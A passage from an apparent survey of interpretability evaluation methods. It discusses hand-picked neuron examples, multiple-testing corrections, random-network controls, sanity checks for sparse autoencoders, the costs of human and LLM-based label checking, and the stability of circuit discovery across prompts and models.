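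This is very close to the imaginary layer in which 1% of the neurons are explainable. Five neurons drawn at random from GPT-2 XL would practically never all score at least 0.8, but the model has over 1,000 neurons that do, enough for 200 papers with five good examples each. OpenAI also found most of the well-explained neurons not very interesting, so a paper that chose the interesting ones would be even less representative. A high score doesn't guarantee a good explanation either, since the explanations that Huang and colleagues found inadequate were all from this top group.

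Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) separated the two kinds of claim in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained sparse autoencoders on a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, and focused on one autoencoder with 4,096 features. They examined a few features in detail, such as one for Arabic script, and called this an existence proof. To argue that the typical feature is interpretable, they had a person rate a large random sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. The features scored much higher than the neurons.

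They also scored all the features automatically. Claude, Anthropic's language model, read a feature's explanation and predicted whether the feature would make a given word fragment more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper's online tool can sort the features randomly, so readers can draw their own sample.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) scored 100 random neurons from each of several language models. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron from the text that activated it most, then used the description to sort 20 new examples into active and silent. Its accuracy was 56.5% for an ordinary model (95% confidence interval 51% to 61%) and 86.6% for a model built to have few neurons active at a time. Even so, someone choosing neurons by hand from the ordinary model could probably have filled a page with convincing ones.

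### Picking examples and testing many hypotheses

Critics of *Zoom In* and other early circuits papers object that these papers rely on a series of chosen examples. They accept that a few clear examples help a reader, but say that typical neurons look much less clear than the published ones, as anyone can check by browsing a public collection of neuron visualisations. They also worry that judging methods by their best results will lead researchers to favour methods that do well in the best case over those that do well on average.

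A second part of the criticism is about multiple testing. A network has very many neurons and even more possible circuits, and someone who looks through enough of them will find some that seem meaningful by accident. If a test wrongly passes 5% of meaningless neurons, it will pass about 102 in a meaningless layer of 2,048. To keep the chance of even one false positive in that layer at 5%, the test would have to wrongly pass only about one meaningless neuron in 41,000. This is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed risk among the neurons tested, as in the earlier bounds for five neurons.

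Human judgement can be much less strict than a 5% test. In the BERT experiments by Bolukbasi and colleagues, two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 14% of the lists of random sentences. At that rate, someone searching 2,048 random lists would find about 287 "patterns" and could then choose the five best.

In the constructed study, luck is a poor explanation of the "dogs" result, though it would be a reasonable one for a very broad label. Dogs appear in 12% of the validation images, so ten random images would all show dogs about six times in ten billion. The chance of this happening for at least one of the layer's 2,048 neurons is roughly one in a million. But a label that fits half of all images, as "outdoors" might, would fit all ten random images for about two neurons in the layer.

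Defenders of selection argue that exploratory work could not happen without it. Nobody can apply seven kinds of test to every neuron in a layer, and a researcher looking for a hypothesis will start where something seems to be happening. The critics largely agree, and want exploratory work to continue as long as researchers are open that it is exploratory. They describe the curve detector work as thorough enough to leave little room for doubt. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls for much stricter testing in general but exempts work meant to generate hypotheses.

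Choosing neurons by hand helps in developing a method, but the same neurons can't then be used to test how often it works. The team could treat its five neurons as exploratory, write down what will count as a success, and then try the method on 29 new neurons drawn at random. After failed replications in their field, psychologists adopted a stricter version of this by registering their analyses before collecting data.

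### The dead salmon

A correction for multiple testing accounts for luck, but not for the possibility that even a network that has learned nothing contains neurons whose top-activating images look alike. To check for this, a researcher needs a random control, which is the same analysis run on an untrained network, such as one with random weights.

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested each of the many small volumes in the brain scan without correcting for the number of tests.

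The paper argues that AI interpretability has the same problem in a worse form. It collects experiments in which researchers applied a method to networks with random weights and still got plausible results:

- Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, can look just as sensible after someone randomises the network's weights.
- Probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from activations, recover information from random networks with high accuracy.
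- Sparse autoencoders find features that look interpretable in untrained language models.
- Searches for circuits, and for high-level algorithms that a network might implement, also return answers for random networks.

If a method gives a convincing explanation of a network that has learned nothing, a convincing explanation alone isn't evidence of learning. The paper therefore proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate, stating its uncertainty and comparing it with explicit alternatives.

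For the comparison, it gives a general recipe. Choose a number *T* that measures how well the explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy. Compute *T* for the trained network, then repeat the whole analysis on *B* randomised copies. The *p*-value, which measures how surprising the real result would be if the network were just another random one, is

*p* = (1 + number of random copies with *T* at least as high) / (*B* + 1).

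The smallest possible value is 1/(*B* + 1), so 20 random copies are enough to get below 0.05.

Three experiments show how comparing a model with randomised copies can change the conclusion. In one, a probe read the sentiment of film reviews from the layers of BERT. Every layer did far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from 100 randomised copies of the same model. In another, a probe identified parts of speech, and only the middle layers did better than the random copies. The third probed Pythia-160m, a small language model, for the latitude and longitude of places. The word embeddings (the numbers that represent each word before the first layer) explained about 45% of the variation, and about 38% after they had passed through random layers. The trained model's final layers did clearly better, so the finding held, but most of what the probe could read was already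 in the embeddings.

Words such as "wonderful" and "awful" indicate a review's sentiment, and much of that information survives a pass through random layers. The sentiment result therefore doesn't mean that BERT lacks information about sentiment. But a probe that beats guessing doesn't show whether the network computed the sentiment or only preserved information already in the words. BERT's advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, though it did not reach significance.

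*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of test a low bar. It considers it a more serious problem that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well, and a random control can't resolve which is right. The sentiment neuron might easily have outperformed an untrained network even if the model also stored sentiment elsewhere.

### Explanation scores for untrained language models

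The control most relevant to neuron labels comes from Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of each model. These versions included one with the model's weights from before training and others with random weights of the same average size and spread as the trained ones.

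They drew 100 features at random from each autoencoder. Another language model wrote an explanation for each feature. It then read passages with certain words marked and used the explanation to judge whether those words had activated the feature. The score was the AUROC of these judgements.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The researchers also ran a control in which each word got new random numbers every time it occurred, so the input had no consistent structure. Its scores were close to chance, which shows that the scoring procedure can give low scores when there is nothing to describe.

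In small models, training made more difference. This fits with an earlier control by Bricken and colleagues, who shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model and trained a new autoencoder. Many of its features responded to a single token (a word or piece of a word), such as "file" or "nature". The researchers could not make much sense of the others, and concluded that training the model had created structure beyond what was in the text.

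Heap and colleagues found a similar difference in kind that the scores had missed. For each feature, they took the share *p*(*t*) of its total activation that fell on each token *t*, and calculated the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p*(*t*) log *p*(*t*).

A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of zero, and entropy rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. Entropy increased from layer to layer in the trained models but tended to stay low in the randomised ones, which suggests that the randomised models' features were mostly tied to one or a few tokens.

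So the high scores on random networks were in a sense correct. If a feature is active only on the word "file", then "the word file" is a correct explanation and deserves a high score. But a high score does not show that the network has learned anything. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They tested one family of models on one dataset, and they mention work on chess in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

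In a follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used normally trained language models but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values or kept them close to their random starting point. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Scores were also close on a test of how well single features track known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and on a test of editing the model through its features (0.73 against 0.72).

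The "random" versions were not entirely random, because each could still learn something. In one of them, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, which leaves room for a sizeable learned component, up to 0.6 times as long as the direction itself. But Korznikov and colleagues also ran tests on artificial data with 3,200 known features. In the more realistic setting, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while accounting for 71% of the variation in the data. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that the standard scores can't be used to confirm that an autoencoder has found the features a model actually uses.

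### A random control for the constructed study

The team could run a control of this kind as follows:

1. Make 20 copies of ResNet-50 and give each new random weights. The network also stores averages that keep its activations in a sensible range, and the team has to recompute these for each copy.
2. Run the 50,000 validation images through every copy and record the activations in the last block.
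3. Apply the labelling method and choose five neurons from each copy in exactly the same way as before. If a person searched the trained layer for the clearest examples, a person has to search the random layers just as hard.
4. Mix the top-ten lists from all 21 networks, and have someone who doesn't know which network each list came from judge whether the images fit the label.
5. Count the neurons in each network whose ten images all fit, and calculate the *p*-value.

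The third step is easy to get wrong. Five hand-picked neurons from the trained network would almost certainly score higher than five random neurons from an untrained one, but the comparison would mix the effects of training and hand-picking.

Suppose that all five chosen neurons also pass in three of the 20 untrained copies. Then *p* = (1 + 3)/21, or 0.19, and the team's perfect result is not unusual. Hand-picking makes this outcome more likely, because the trained network can't score higher than five out of five and an untrained copy needs only five good neurons to match it. The control is more informative when the team samples neurons at random. If the labels fit 80% of sampled neurons in the trained network and 30% in the untrained copies, the team can attribute the difference of 50 percentage points to training.

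Other controls answer other questions, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to report which one they used. Applied to the team's study, its suggestions look roughly like this:

| What the team randomises | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| All the weights | Whether the result depends on training at all |
| Only the weights of the last block | Whether it depends on what that block learned, or was already present in the block's input |
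| The directions in the layer, by replacing each neuron with a random combination of neurons | Whether single neurons are easier to label than arbitrary directions |
| The pairing of labels and image lists | How often a label fits ten images that belong to a different neuron |

The third row matters most for a claim about neurons. In BERT, annotators saw patterns in random directions about as often as in neurons, so passing the first control doesn't show that neurons are more interpretable than random directions.

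If the untrained copies produced neurons with matching labels, the labels would probably be simple. La Rosa and colleagues found that their method gives labels such as "black or blue or grey" to untrained networks, and ten very blue photographs would all fit "blue". Such a result would show that a network can pass the team's test, ten matching images out of ten, without having learned anything, but "dogs" could still be the right label for the trained neuron, and the trained network could still have neurons for objects. The team would need to compare the same kinds of label in both networks, for instance by counting only labels that name objects. If the trained network had many of these and the untrained copies had none, training would have made an important difference even if the overall match rates were identical.

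If no untrained copy passed, the team could rule out the images and the architecture alone as the explanation for the match. The labels could still be too broad, because the control uses the same lenient test on ten top-activating images.

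## What a fuller check costs

The hypothetical team doesn't report what its method costs, so a reader can't tell whether it stopped at five neurons by choice or because it couldn't afford more. If labelling a neuron costs one cent, labelling all 2,048 in the layer costs about $20, and showing only five is odd. If it costs $500, five neurons are a reasonable start, but the layer would cost over $1 million, and the method is probably too expensive to use on a whole model even if every label is correct. Neither price justifies hand-picking the five neurons, because labelling five random ones would cost no more.

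### Producing labels, checking them and running the computers

Producing a label and checking it both take computing time. Recording the activations takes relatively little, but methods differ enormously in how much they need after that. Oikarinen and colleagues estimated how long several methods would take to label all 2,048 neurons in the last block of ResNet-50 on one graphics card.

| Method | How it labels a neuron | Time for the layer |
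|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | Compares activations with a list of words, using an image-text model | 5 minutes |
| INVERT | Searches class names for the highest AUROC | 1 hour |
| Linear Explanations | Fits a weighted sum of concepts | 1 hour |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Has language models describe the top-activating images | 55 hours |
| MAIA | Has a language model design and run experiments on the neuron | 255 hours |
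| Clustered Compositional Explanations | Combines three concepts in each of five activation ranges | 275 hours |

These times limited how much of the layer the researchers could examine. They labelled every neuron with the fast methods, but only 984 with the slowest and 100 with MAIA, and they gave cost as the reason for the smaller samples.

MAIA also costs money, because it relies on a commercial language model. It looks at a neuron's top-activating images, generates or edits pictures to test hypotheses, and writes a description. Oikarinen and colleagues paid about $65 for 100 random neurons of ResNet-50 and $116 for 100 of ViT-B/16. Those prices include second attempts for about 10 of the ResNet neurons and 20 of the ViT neurons, because the first run produced no description for them. At those rates, describing the whole ResNet layer would cost about $1,330, and describing the 3,072 neurons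 of the ViT layer would cost about $3,560.

They had already replaced MAIA's original language model with a cheaper and better one. They also tried free models, which failed to write working code or lost track of the images. *AnyBottle* (2026) has since included a MAIA-style agent with a shortened prompt for models that run on the user's own hardware, so there may now be more models to choose from. Substitutions like these are common when a method is expensive, and the version other people test then differs slightly from the one in the original paper.

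Checking is a separate expense, but the standard procedure for language models scores each feature through its software-written explanation. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) argue that this makes it hard to separate the feature's interpretability from the quality of the explanation and the evaluation. A team that uses a cheaper model to write its explanations may therefore wrongly conclude that its features are hard to interpret.

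### Labelling every image

*Beyond Top Activations* examines what it would take for people to check labels over the whole dataset, not only on top-activating images. It is the published version of *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* and appeared at CVPR, a computer vision conference. Many numbers changed between the two versions, and the figures below come from the published one unless stated otherwise.

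The raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each task showed an explanation and 15 images, and the rater selected the images that fit. The researchers paid the rater $0.05 and the marketplace $0.01, so one judgement of one image cost $0.004. With three raters per image, a full check of one explanation costs

50,000 × 3 × $0.004 = $600.

Checking all 2,048 neurons in the layer would cost about $1.2 million. The researchers reduced this cost by choosing more informative images and making better use of each rating.

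### Choosing which images to pay for

They scored each explanation by the correlation between the neuron's activations and the concept, a measure that passes both of the sanity tests described earlier. A correlation is an average, so a researcher can estimate it from a sample. Let *ā*ᵢ be the activation on image *i*, minus the mean activation and divided by the standard deviation, and let *c̄*ᵢ be the same for the concept's list of 1s and 0s. Then

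correlation = the average of *h*ᵢ over all images, where *h*ᵢ = *ā*ᵢ × *c̄*ᵢ.

Averaging *h*ᵢ over 180 randomly drawn images is reasonable for dogs but unreliable for pugs, because only 50 of the 50,000 images show pugs. A random sample of 180 would contain no pugs 84% of the time.

A dataset of ten images is enough to show the solution. The neuron's activation is 1 on the only image of a dog and on an image of a fox, and 0 on the other eight.

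| Image | *ā* | *c̄* | *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Fox | 2 | −1/3 | −2/3 |
| Each of the other eight | −1/2 | −1/3 | 1/6 |

The ten values of *h* add up to 6.67, so the correlation is 0.67, and most of it comes from the dog. An estimate from a single random image will be 6 one time in ten, and −0.67 or 0.17 otherwise. These estimates are right on average, but their standard deviation is 1.8.

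Importance sampling reduces this spread in three steps:

1. Draw image *i* with probability *q*ᵢ instead of 1/10.
2. Multiply its *h*ᵢ by (1/10)/*q*ᵢ. An image with five times its normal chance of selection then counts for a fifth as much. The expected result is Σ *q*ᵢ × *h*ᵢ × (1/10)/*q*ᵢ = Σ *h*ᵢ/10, which is the correlation, whatever probabilities the researcher chose. (She only has to give every image with a non-zero *h* some chance.)
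3. To make the estimates vary as little as possible, set *q*ᵢ in proportion to the size of *h*ᵢ, ignoring its sign. The sizes add up to 8, so the dog gets a probability of 6/8, or 75%, the fox 8.3%, and each of the others 2.1%.

Every draw now gives an estimate of 0.8, except the fox, which gives −0.8. The average is still 0.67, but the standard deviation falls from 1.8 to 0.44. That makes the variance about 16 times smaller, so a researcher needs about a sixteenth as many images for the same precision.

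But the best probabilities depend on which images show a dog, which isn't known until the raters have checked. Oikarinen and colleagues used SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, to guess which images do. If SigLIP gave a dog image a very low score, that image would have almost no chance of selection and an enormous weight if selected. To prevent this, they blended the SigLIP-based probabilities with those of ordinary random sampling, giving the latter a 20% share, so no image can have a weight above 5.

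On real neurons, this reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13. The reduction depends on SigLIP recognising the concept. In a simulation with perfect raters and 180 images per neuron, the average relative error in the estimated correlation fell from 68% to 9% for the half of the layer whose concepts SigLIP recognised almost perfectly. For neurons whose concepts it recognised little better than chance, the error stayed at 27%. The method therefore helps least with unusual concepts, where a human opinion is most useful.

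### Correcting for mistaken raters

The raters were experienced US workers with approval rates above 98%, but about 23% of their answers disagreed with ImageNet's labels. For a rare concept, errors at that rate would far outnumber the correct matches. If one rater judged all 50,000 images for "pugs" and was equally likely to be wrong about any of them, she would correctly mark about 38 pugs and wrongly mark about 11,500 other images. A majority vote of three raters would still wrongly mark about 6,700.

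Bayes' rule handles this by starting from the odds that an image shows the concept before any rater has looked at it. Each "yes" multiplies those odds by 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3, because a rater is that much more likely to say yes when the concept is present than when it is absent. Each "no" divides the odds by the same number. Oikarinen and colleagues tried two starting probabilities, 5% for every image and SigLIP's estimate for each image. The table shows the resulting probability that the concept is present, with 50% as an example of a SigLIP estimate.

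| "Yes" votes out of three | Majority vote | Starting from 5% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.03 |

When a concept is rare, two votes out of three are weak evidence. The Bayesian score accounts for this, and it reduced the number of ratings needed per image by a factor of about 3. *Beyond Top Activations* puts the total saving from the score and the better choice of images at about 40 times.

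The assumption that raters are equally likely to err on every image is surely wrong, since few people would mistake a spoon for a pug. But when the researchers let the error rate vary between images, the results were slightly worse. Better raters would help more. When three of the researchers rated images for the same test neurons, their agreement above chance was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.40 for the paid workers.

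### How the figures changed between versions

The published study covers 100 random neurons from each of two models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, and five labelling methods, for a total of 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs. The first version had the same design but fewer ratings.

| | First version, 2025 | Published version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rater error | 13% | 23% |
| Saving from choosing images | 30 times | 13 times |
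| Saving from combining ratings | 5 times | 3 times |
| Images and raters per explanation | 90 images, 2 raters | 180 images, 3 raters |
| Cost per explanation | $0.72 | $2.16 |
| Total cost | $720 | $2,160 |
| Expected error, starting from SigLIP | 12% | 20% |
| Expected error, starting from a flat probability | 16% | 25% |

The researchers spent three times as much per explanation and expected a larger error, probably because the first version estimated rater error and savings from five neurons with clear concepts, such as lizards, and 300 images per neuron. The published version used ten neurons and 600 images per neuron. Details of the method also changed, so the larger test may not explain the whole difference, but the first estimate of savings was clearly optimistic.

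An expected error of 20% to 25% is large for a single neuron. If the true correlation is 0.20, a typical estimate would be about 0.15 or 0.25. Many of these errors cancel out in an average over 100 neurons, so the study is much more reliable for comparing methods than for judging one label.

### What the study found

The table gives the average correlations from the published version. Linear Explanations could use only one concept per neuron here to keep the comparison fair.

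| Method | ResNet-50, flat start | ResNet-50, SigLIP start | ViT-B/16, flat start | ViT-B/16, SigLIP start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

All of these correlations are low. A correlation of 0.2 means that the label accounts for about 4% of the variation in the neuron's activation, because that share is the square of the correlation. Rater noise lowers the scores, but an automatic evaluation without raters still gave Linear Explanations only 0.24 on ResNet-50 and 0.30 on ViT-B/16. A yes-or-no label also can't track how strongly a neuron responds. Some neurons did far better than average. Several in ViT-B/16 had correlations above 0.5, and one in that model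 seems to be active only on ibexes and mountain goats.

Linear Explanations came first in every column, which the researchers attribute to its being the only method designed to describe the whole range of activations. Its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant for either model with a flat start. The lead was significant with the SigLIP start, but Linear Explanations had also used a SigLIP model to choose its labels, so the scoring may favour it.

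Spending more did not produce better labels. MAIA came last on ResNet-50 in both columns, behind CLIP-Dissect, which labels the entire layer in five minutes. Oikarinen and colleagues think the methods based on language models focus too much on top-activating images and produce descriptions that vary more in quality.

In the first version, with a flat start, Describe-and-Dissect ranked second of the five methods on ResNet-50 and last on ViT-B/16, which seemed to show that its quality depends heavily on the model. In the published version it ranks third on both. There had been little reason to believe it was really last on ViT-B/16, because its gap to the next method was only 0.010, with standard errors of about 0.015.

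SigLIP can also sometimes replace human raters. Its judgements alone gave an error only about 15% higher than the human study's. The researchers recommend using SigLIP alone if the budget allows fewer than 100 human ratings per neuron, which cost $0.40, and combining its judgements with human ratings if the budget allows between 100 and about 1,000. These comparisons used ImageNet classes as the correct answers. SigLIP might do worse on labels such as "wrinkled surfaces", which have no ready-made list of correct images.

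### Prices for language models

Software can both write and check explanations of text features, so the price per feature is much lower than for MAIA. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) put the cost of explaining 1,000 neurons with GPT-4 at $200 for five different prompts, or about four cents per explanation. At that price, one explanation for each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons would have cost about $12,300.

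Recent methods check explanations more thoroughly for less money. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) proposes an explanation, tests it against real activations and revises it. This takes 13 calls to a language model and costs $0.006 per feature, or $6 per 1,000, which is 34 times as expensive as asking once for a label. With the most expensive models, the projected price is under $125 per 1,000 features. All of these figures are extrapolated from 26 features.

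The choice of language model often matters more than the method. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) estimates that describing every feature in one GPT-2 dictionary would cost about $65 with GPT-4o-mini and $1,088 with GPT-4o. (A dictionary here is the set of features that a sparse autoencoder has learned.) The number of tokens is the same, and the larger model simply charges about 17 times as much for each. The paper gives the calculation:

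cost per feature = input price × (prompt tokens + feature tokens) + output price × output tokens.

A reader can put next year's prices into this formula, which is impossible when a paper gives only a total in dollars.

Checking tends to use more tokens than explaining. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports about 4,200 tokens per feature for the explanation and 26,650 for the evaluation, which it gives to a cheaper model. Together they cost about $0.0235 per feature. A single prompt activated an average of 4,188 features in Llama-3.2-1B and 5,190 in Gemma-2-2B, counting repeats, so interpreting all of them could cost around $98 and $122 per prompt, respectively. The paper instead keeps the 100 that seem to matter most for the model's answer, at a cost of at most $2.35. This is a sensible saving, but a success rate measured on those 100 gives no information about the features the method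 discarded.

Checking a whole model can cost thousands of dollars. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) tests an automatic scorer called Jev, which costs $931 per 100,000 features with 100 passages for each feature. An older approach using a 70-billion-parameter model would cost an estimated $3,600 for the same number of features. One set of dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, covering all 26 layers, has 425,984 features, so checking every one would cost about $4,000 with Jev and $15,300 with the older approach. A low price is only useful if the scores depend on the explanations, and Jev passed a basic control for this. When each explanation was paired with the wrong feature, Jev's accuracy in one test was 50.4%, close to guessing.

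### How cost grows with the model

If *N* is the number of neurons a team wants to label and *n* the number whose labels it checks, then

total cost = running the model + *N* × price per label + *n* × price per check.

Larger models have more neurons (*N*), and each pass takes longer, but the sample size *n* doesn't have to grow. Twenty-nine random neurons without a failure support the 90% claim whether the layer has 2,000 neurons or two million. The expense of checking every neuron is therefore a poor reason not to test a claim about most of them. Methods that examine combinations of neurons scale much worse. A layer of 2,048 neurons has about 2.1 million pairs, so at one cent per pair, checking them all would cost about $21,000.

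A useful cost analysis gives the price per neuron (separately for labelling and checking), the computing time and the hardware, and shows how each grows with the size of the model. It should also include failed and earlier runs, because a new user will probably have some too. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), which uses AI agents to build interpretable models, is a good example. One of its searches, on the visual cortex, cost $539 for the final run and about $4,500 for the earlier exploratory runs. Reporting only the final run would have understated the cost by a factor of about nine. The cost table also lists what it leaves out, including the computing time for running the models.

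### A budget for the constructed study

The team's 50 judgements would have cost $0.20 at the Mechanical Turk rate. The team probably made the judgements itself, because a single paid rater with a 23% error rate would approve all ten images for a perfectly labelled neuron only about 7% of the time.

Suppose that the team's method costs as much as MAIA, $0.65 per neuron, and that each check costs $2.16.

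| What the team labels and checks | Neurons | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample from the last block | 29 | $81 |
| A random sample of 29 from each of the four blocks | 116 | $326 |
| The whole last block | 2,048 | $5,755 |

An error of 20% to 25% would leave some neurons near the team's threshold for success in doubt, but the team could spend more on testing those. Even then, at MAIA's price, a proper test of the claim about the last block would cost about as much as a textbook. If the team's method is far more expensive, the team may have been able to afford only five neurons. In that case it should have reported the price, because a price that high would rule out using the method on the rest of the model.

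## Repeating the study on new inputs, other layers and other models

Suppose the team spends the $81 and finds that its labels are correct for all 29 random neurons, which supports the 90% claim about the last block. All the evidence would still come from one layer of one network and one collection of photographs, and the team could only find out whether the result holds elsewhere by repeating the study there. Researchers have looked at this most closely for circuits in language models, by rerunning the search for a circuit on new prompts and checking whether they find the same one.

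### Finding the same circuit twice

A circuit search treats the network as a graph whose nodes are parts of the network, such as neurons or attention heads (which carry information from one word to another). An edge joins two nodes if one receives the other's output. A circuit is a small set of nodes or edges that supposedly carries out one behaviour. A common test behaviour is picking the right name. After "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a book to", the model should continue with "Anna".

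To score an edge *e*, the researcher takes a prompt *x* and a changed version *x*′, for example with other names. She runs the model on *x*, but gives that one edge the value it had on *x*′:

*S*(*e*, *x*, *x*′) = output on *x* with *e* set to its value on *x*′ − ordinary output on *x*.

She averages *S* over her prompts and keeps the edges with the largest averages. Other prompts would give slightly different averages, so an edge near the cut-off can enter or leave the circuit. The Jaccard index measures how much the edges of the circuits from two sets of prompts overlap.

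Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, ran this test on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using three tasks. These were picking the right name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a span of years with a later year. They used EAP-IG, a fast approximation of the scores above, and drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts, as for single neurons. They also recorded the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the whole model.

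| What changed between searches | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling of the prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of the same size with a Jaccard index of *J* share 2*J*/(1 + *J*) of their edges. At 0.561, two circuits of 100 edges would have about 72 in common. The errors matter as much as the overlap, because a circuit that disagrees with the model on 44% of prompts is a poor account of the behaviour even if every search returns it.

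Resampling unexpectedly gives the worst result. A bootstrap sample is supposed to imitate a new dataset of the same size, so the first two rows should be about equal. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than to sampling noise, but new datasets also have sampling noise. A difference in dataset size might explain the gap. The third row covers only two of the tasks, because the verb prompts were too simple to paraphrase.

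Stability was lower in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small, and fine-tuning Llama to follow instructions made little difference. A method developed on a small model may therefore be less stable on a large one. But this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the two model families also differ in other ways.

Some of the instability comes from the model. When the researchers calculated the scores exactly for GPT-2 small, an edge's score typically varied between prompts by about half its average. With a fast approximation, the variation was often larger than the average. The researcher's settings also matter. In the instruction-tuned Llama, two searches on the years task differed only in how they combined the scores and what they substituted for the original activations. One returned 28 edges and the other 10, and only three edges were in both (a Jaccard index of 0.086).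 Yet their circuit errors were almost the same, at 19% and 20%. A researcher who had run only one of these searches would have had no sign that the other circuit existed.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap samples is above 0.8. They also point out a weakness of the index: it counts every edge equally, so a circuit with a stable core could score only 0.56 because its unimportant edges change.

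Circuits made of single neurons may be less stable than circuits made of larger parts. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) examined how two protein language models detect repeated segments. It searched for circuits with five random seeds and kept the parts that appeared in at least four of the five circuits. In ESM-3, 149 of the 180 attention heads that appeared in any circuit passed this test (83%), but only 3,394 of 9,461 neurons did (36%). In ESM-C, 82% of heads and 18% of neurons passed.

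### Why the circuit changes

If the search method causes the instability, a better method should reduce it. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that this is part of the answer. EAP-IG moves the input from *x*′ to *x* in *K* small steps. At each step *k*, it records the gradient *g*ₖ, which is how sensitive the output is to the edge's activation *a* at that point. It then multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation:

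EAP-IG score = (*a*ₖ₌*K* − *a*ₖ₌0) × (Σ *g*ₖ) / *K*.

Their method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change in the activation during that same step:

CEAP score = Σ *g*ₖ × (*a*ₖ₊₁ − *a*ₖ).

A two-step example shows the difference. Suppose the activation stays at 0 in the first step and rises to 1 in the second, while the gradient is 4 in the first and 0 in the second. The activation changes only when the output is insensitive to it, so the edge contributes nothing. CEAP gives the edge a score of 4 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, whereas EAP-IG gives it 1 × (4 + 0)/2 = 2 and might include it in the circuit.

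Wu and colleagues compared CEAP and EAP-IG on four language models. For each task, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and calculated the Jaccard index for all six pairs of resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well.

A better score did not help with changes in wording. The researchers took 1,000 verb-agreement prompts built from different templates (sentence patterns with slots for the words) and found a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits within a group and almost none across groups. Noise can't explain this, since it would have reduced the overlap within the groups too. A circuit averaged over both groups may therefore describe neither of them well. Differences between circuits can also mislead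 someone who edits the model. In one case, the researchers used a circuit from one prompt to push the model towards plural verbs on another prompt, and the model moved towards singular verbs instead.

They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because nobody can test every possible template, which goes further than the evidence. The number of templates is unlimited, but the verb templates activated two groups of circuits rather than one circuit each, and a few groups might cover most of what people write. However, nobody can yet reliably predict which group a new template will belong to. Training models with most of their weights at zero, which tends to give smaller circuits, didn't clearly solve the problem, because it increased the overlap between different tasks as well as between templates.

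A circuit that changes across inputs may accurately describe an inconsistent model. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight, and scored the edges of the model gemma-2-2b separately for each type. Grouping types with similar edge rankings produced about five families. Problems with the longer number first fell into a different family from problems with the longer number second. A model with one procedure for addition would treat 345,678 + 12 and 12 + 345,678 alike, but gemma-2-2b's accuracy differed by more than 20% for some pairs of this kind. With a looser threshold, all 64 types formed a single family, so their circuits do share some parts.

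More data reduces sampling noise, but it doesn't change whether the model uses one procedure or two. A researcher therefore learns more by reporting the overlap within and between templates than by pooling all her prompts. The same applies to neurons in image models, where the comparison is within and between sources of pictures.

### Circuits with a guarantee

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to prove that a circuit won't change when the data change slightly. Their method can be added to any search method. For image models, it works as follows:

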